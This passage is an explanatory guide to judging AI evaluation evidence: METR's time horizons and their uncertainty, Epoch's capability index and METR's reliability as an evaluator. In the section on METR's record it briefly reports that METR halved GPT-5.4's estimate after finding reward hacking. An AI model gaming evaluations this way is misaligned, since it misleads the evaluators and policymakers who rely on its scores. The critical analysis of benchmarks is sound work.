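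"Half the time" also needs care. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again would have helped with the mixed group only. Most employers would want better odds than even, too. In the curve described earlier, a model with a 50% horizon of *h* has an 80% horizon of:

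h × (1/4)^(1/b)

If b is 1, a 50% horizon of 27 hours corresponds to an 80% horizon of just under seven hours. METR also publishes 80% horizons, and a minister thinking about unsupervised work should ask for those.

The task mix also limits the claim. METR's established suite consists mainly of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity problems with clear instructions and automatic scoring. The people who set the human times were professionals with about five years' experience on average, but they had no prior context for each problem. METR therefore compares a two-hour task to two hours' work by a new hire, and warns that an eight-hour horizon wouldn't mean AI could automate every job. The agents it tested did worse on messier tasks, and scored substantially lower when people judged the whole piece of work than when automatic tests did.

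The November report includes some tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has criticised many AI evaluations, welcomed the more creative tasks and said the field needed far more work on them.

The intervals matter more than the central line for judging uncertainty. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which takes its figures from METR's data file, gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of about 4.9 hours, with a nearly fourfold range from 2.7 to 10.4 hours. ErnestScribbler found that the intervals should be about 14% wider, because METR treats the human times as exact. Counting people's failed attempts would also raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR itself, however, suspects that the horizons are too high,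 because an employee who knew the project would probably finish faster than its contractors did.

The trend is sturdier than the individual horizons, but small changes in it compound. In January 2026 METR (2026) replaced its original analysis with Time Horizon 1.1, which used more tasks. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The table starts with a 27-hour horizon and applies each estimate for a year:

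| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Horizon after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original analysis | 165 days | 4.6 times | 125 hours |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 187 hours |
| November 2026 report | About 3.6 months | 10 times | 272 hours |

All three estimates imply very fast progress, but for the same date they range from three to seven working weeks. A law therefore shouldn't depend on the exact month in which models reach some threshold.

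Critics have attacked both the data and how people use it. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks covered the range from one to four hours, where the best models of 2025 fell. Two more successes would raise the success rate in that range by 14 percentage points. The task topics were public, so a developer could have trained its models on similar problems, perhaps unintentionally. That was a fair criticism of the early figures, and it is a good reason to ask how many of the new tasks take longer than 16 hours.

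*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% reliability, horizons estimated from models' scores on a general index were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's research and 41 times as long as those in Google's. This gap is a serious problem for anyone who uses the curve to predict real research output. It casts less doubt on METR's measurements, because Naam's high figures are extrapolations from another index, and METR had already said that messy work is harder for AI than its test tasks.

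The report is good evidence that public models are getting better very quickly at long technical tasks whose results a computer can check. A policymaker could reasonably use it to decide that safety rules need review every few months instead of every few years. The report is weak evidence about jobs that depend on judgement, colleagues or knowledge of an organisation. The case for urgency would weaken if a separate group built its own long tasks and found a much longer doubling time. The case would be much stronger if the companies' internal figures started to rise at the rate METR found.

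### Fable 5.2's lead on the Epoch index

A new researcher choosing a model to study may start with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single number. On 11 November 2026, Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, beating GPT-6 Astra's 169. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), also published by Epoch, reported that a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had roughly tied with Fable 5.2 within a week. The two OpenAI names are easy to confuse, so a careless reader could wrongly believe that Fable 5.2 was five points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra.

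An ordinary average wouldn't work for an index like this, because models take different benchmarks and some benchmarks are much harder than others. Epoch launched the index in 2025 with a method from exam marking called item response theory. Ho, Denain and colleagues explain it in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). The expected score of a model on a benchmark is:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

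C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope, a, measures how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A computer finds the values that best fit all the available scores at once. Two models that never took the same test can then be compared, provided that other models' scores link the tests they did take.

The numbers have no natural zero. Epoch fixed the original scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, so a model with 174 isn't "16% better" than one with 150. Suppose a benchmark has a slope of 0.1 per point. A model five points more capable would score 62% where a weaker model scored 50%. If the benchmark were easier and the weaker model scored 95%, the stronger one would score 97%, a difference small enough for a few wrong answer keys to hide. Once models score near 100% on most of the benchmarks in an index, their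 ranking depends on the few hard ones.

Epoch's analysis in September 2026 found that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year. At that rate, five points is roughly four months of progress, a substantial lead in a field where companies release new models every few months. But the gap is only a lead if it is larger than the uncertainty in the scores. If each score had a 95% margin of error of three points and the errors were unrelated, combining them as in the LiveMCPBench example would give a margin of about 4.2 points for the difference. A gap of five points would then be meaningful, but a gap of two wouldn't. With margins of four points each, the combined margin would be 5.7, and even a five-point gap would leave some doubt. The real calculation is more complicated, because a fault in a benchmark that both models took may affect them equally and partly cancel out. The researcher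 should use the actual intervals from Epoch's data rather than guess them.

The researcher could more usefully spend an hour with that data checking whether one benchmark is responsible for the lead, by removing each benchmark in turn and fitting the index again. If Fable 5.2 stays ahead of GPT-6 Astra every time, the lead is broad. If the lead disappears when a particular coding test is removed, the claim should be limited to coding. Overall and coding rankings can differ, as when GPT-6 Astra led the same index overall but not in software engineering. The researcher should also record the date of the download, because new results can change the fit and move old scores.

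Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, makes a deeper objection to reading distances on any such scale. The paper argues that nobody has a measure of AI capability with equal units, in the way that each degree Celsius is the same difference in temperature. Higher scores usually mean better models, so the order is fairly reliable, but the step from 169 to 174 may not be as large as the step from 150 to 155. The formula treats them as equal because of a mathematical choice, not because of anything observed in what the models can do. Claims that a model "beat the trend" rely on this choice, unlike a claim that it came first.

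Epoch also has ties to AI companies. OpenAI funded Epoch's FrontierMath benchmark, and researchers from Google DeepMind helped develop the index, which ranks Google's models. Neither tie gives Epoch an obvious reason to favour Anthropic, so the ties do little to undermine this particular record.

A different kind of test gives some support for a real improvement. METR (2026) tried an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5.2, and judged it substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR again relied partly on information from Anthropic, so the test wasn't wholly independent. It also compared two Claude models, so it can't show which company is ahead.

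The most useful warning comes from Hong, who reports that Epoch gave six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its own work. None of them, including the index's two joint leaders, met the standard Epoch expects of employees.

Fable 5.2 therefore did take the record in early November, by a margin large enough to take seriously, but had lost its clear lead by 17 November. The index doesn't support calling either model "the best" now. A researcher should choose between them by testing both on a small sample of the work they have in mind. A later gap of several points would be a reason to reconsider if it remained no matter which one benchmark was removed.

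### METR's record

METR appears in so many AI stories that its reliability matters beyond any single report. Readers can judge that reliability from four kinds of evidence in its history: the corrections it has made, the unwelcome findings it has published, its outside ties and what its critics have found.

It is hard to judge an evaluator by how many corrections it publishes. One that publishes many may be honest or careless, and one that publishes none may be excellent or secretive. It helps to ask how large the errors were, whether the evaluator explained them, and whether the corrections always worked in its favour.

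METR keeps a public log of changes to its time horizons, and it doesn't appear to correct errors in only one direction. On 3 March 2026 it recorded a mistake in regularisation, a technique that stops a fitted curve from following the data too closely. The mistake had inflated the newest and most widely quoted results. METR (2026) explained later that month that the fix had cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on older ones. It also warned that results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis as fewer tasks remained that models couldn't do. By contrast, the Time Horizon 1.1 revision had made recent progress look faster. METR also halved its estimate for GPT-5.4 after finding reward hacking.

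METR's willingness to publish awkward results is at least as informative. It ran a randomised trial which found that AI tools from early 2025 slowed experienced open-source developers down. This was unwelcome both to companies selling those tools and to people warning that AI would soon automate research. METR could easily have left this famous result alone, but it tried to update the study and published the problems it met. Some developers refused to take part, or kept back tasks, because they expected AI to speed those tasks up, so the new data probably left out the work on which AI helped most. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that newer tools do seem to speed developers up, but that the trial method is now unreliable and the true effect is probably larger than the raw data suggest.

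METR has been similarly frank about tests that didn't work. In June 2026, it ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to find a quick upper limit on the model's abilities, but reported that it couldn't establish one (METR, 2026). It still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this judgement partly on evidence from Anthropic. Readers can clearly distinguish that judgement from the test result.

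METR has extensive ties to AI companies. Its home page lists past partnerships with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and METR says the companies have given it access to models and tokens for evaluations, research and engineering. It also helps companies with their safety policies. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) records that its staff contributed to both the STREAM reporting standard and AEF-1, the standard for evaluators' independence, so METR helped write the rules that outsiders use to judge its disclosures. Its summary on Mythos 5.2 came with the same terms as the one on Mythos 5.1. These facts are all public. The evaluator's job talks with Anthropic are more concerning because the AEF-1 checklist didn't show them.

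Outsiders have examined METR's numbers more closely than those of most evaluators, largely because METR publishes data and code, which helped ErnestScribbler and Fithian reanalyse the numbers. Fithian also recommended that readers look at diagnostic plots alongside the headline figures. METR's November report has an appendix of time-horizon diagnostics. The critics have found weaknesses, but no sign that METR invented or hid a result.

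Later progress was faster than METR's long-run doubling time of about 196 days implied, so the trend was certainly not hype. But most of the evidence for this comes from METR's own tasks, and no separate organisation has yet confirmed it the way the crowd confirmed Goldman's eclipse. The internal figures that Naam compares with the forecasts also suggest that success on METR's tasks may translate poorly into ordinary research.

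METR's record justifies a good deal of trust in its factual statements, such as what it tested, what it saw and what a company removed. Its time horizons deserve trust as rough measurements with wide margins of error. Its overall judgements of risk deserve less trust when most of the evidence is secret, as in the November assessment of Anthropic. Evidence that METR had dropped a damaging finding to keep its access would immediately reduce this trust. Similar conclusions from a second evaluator with the same access and no ties to METR would increase it.
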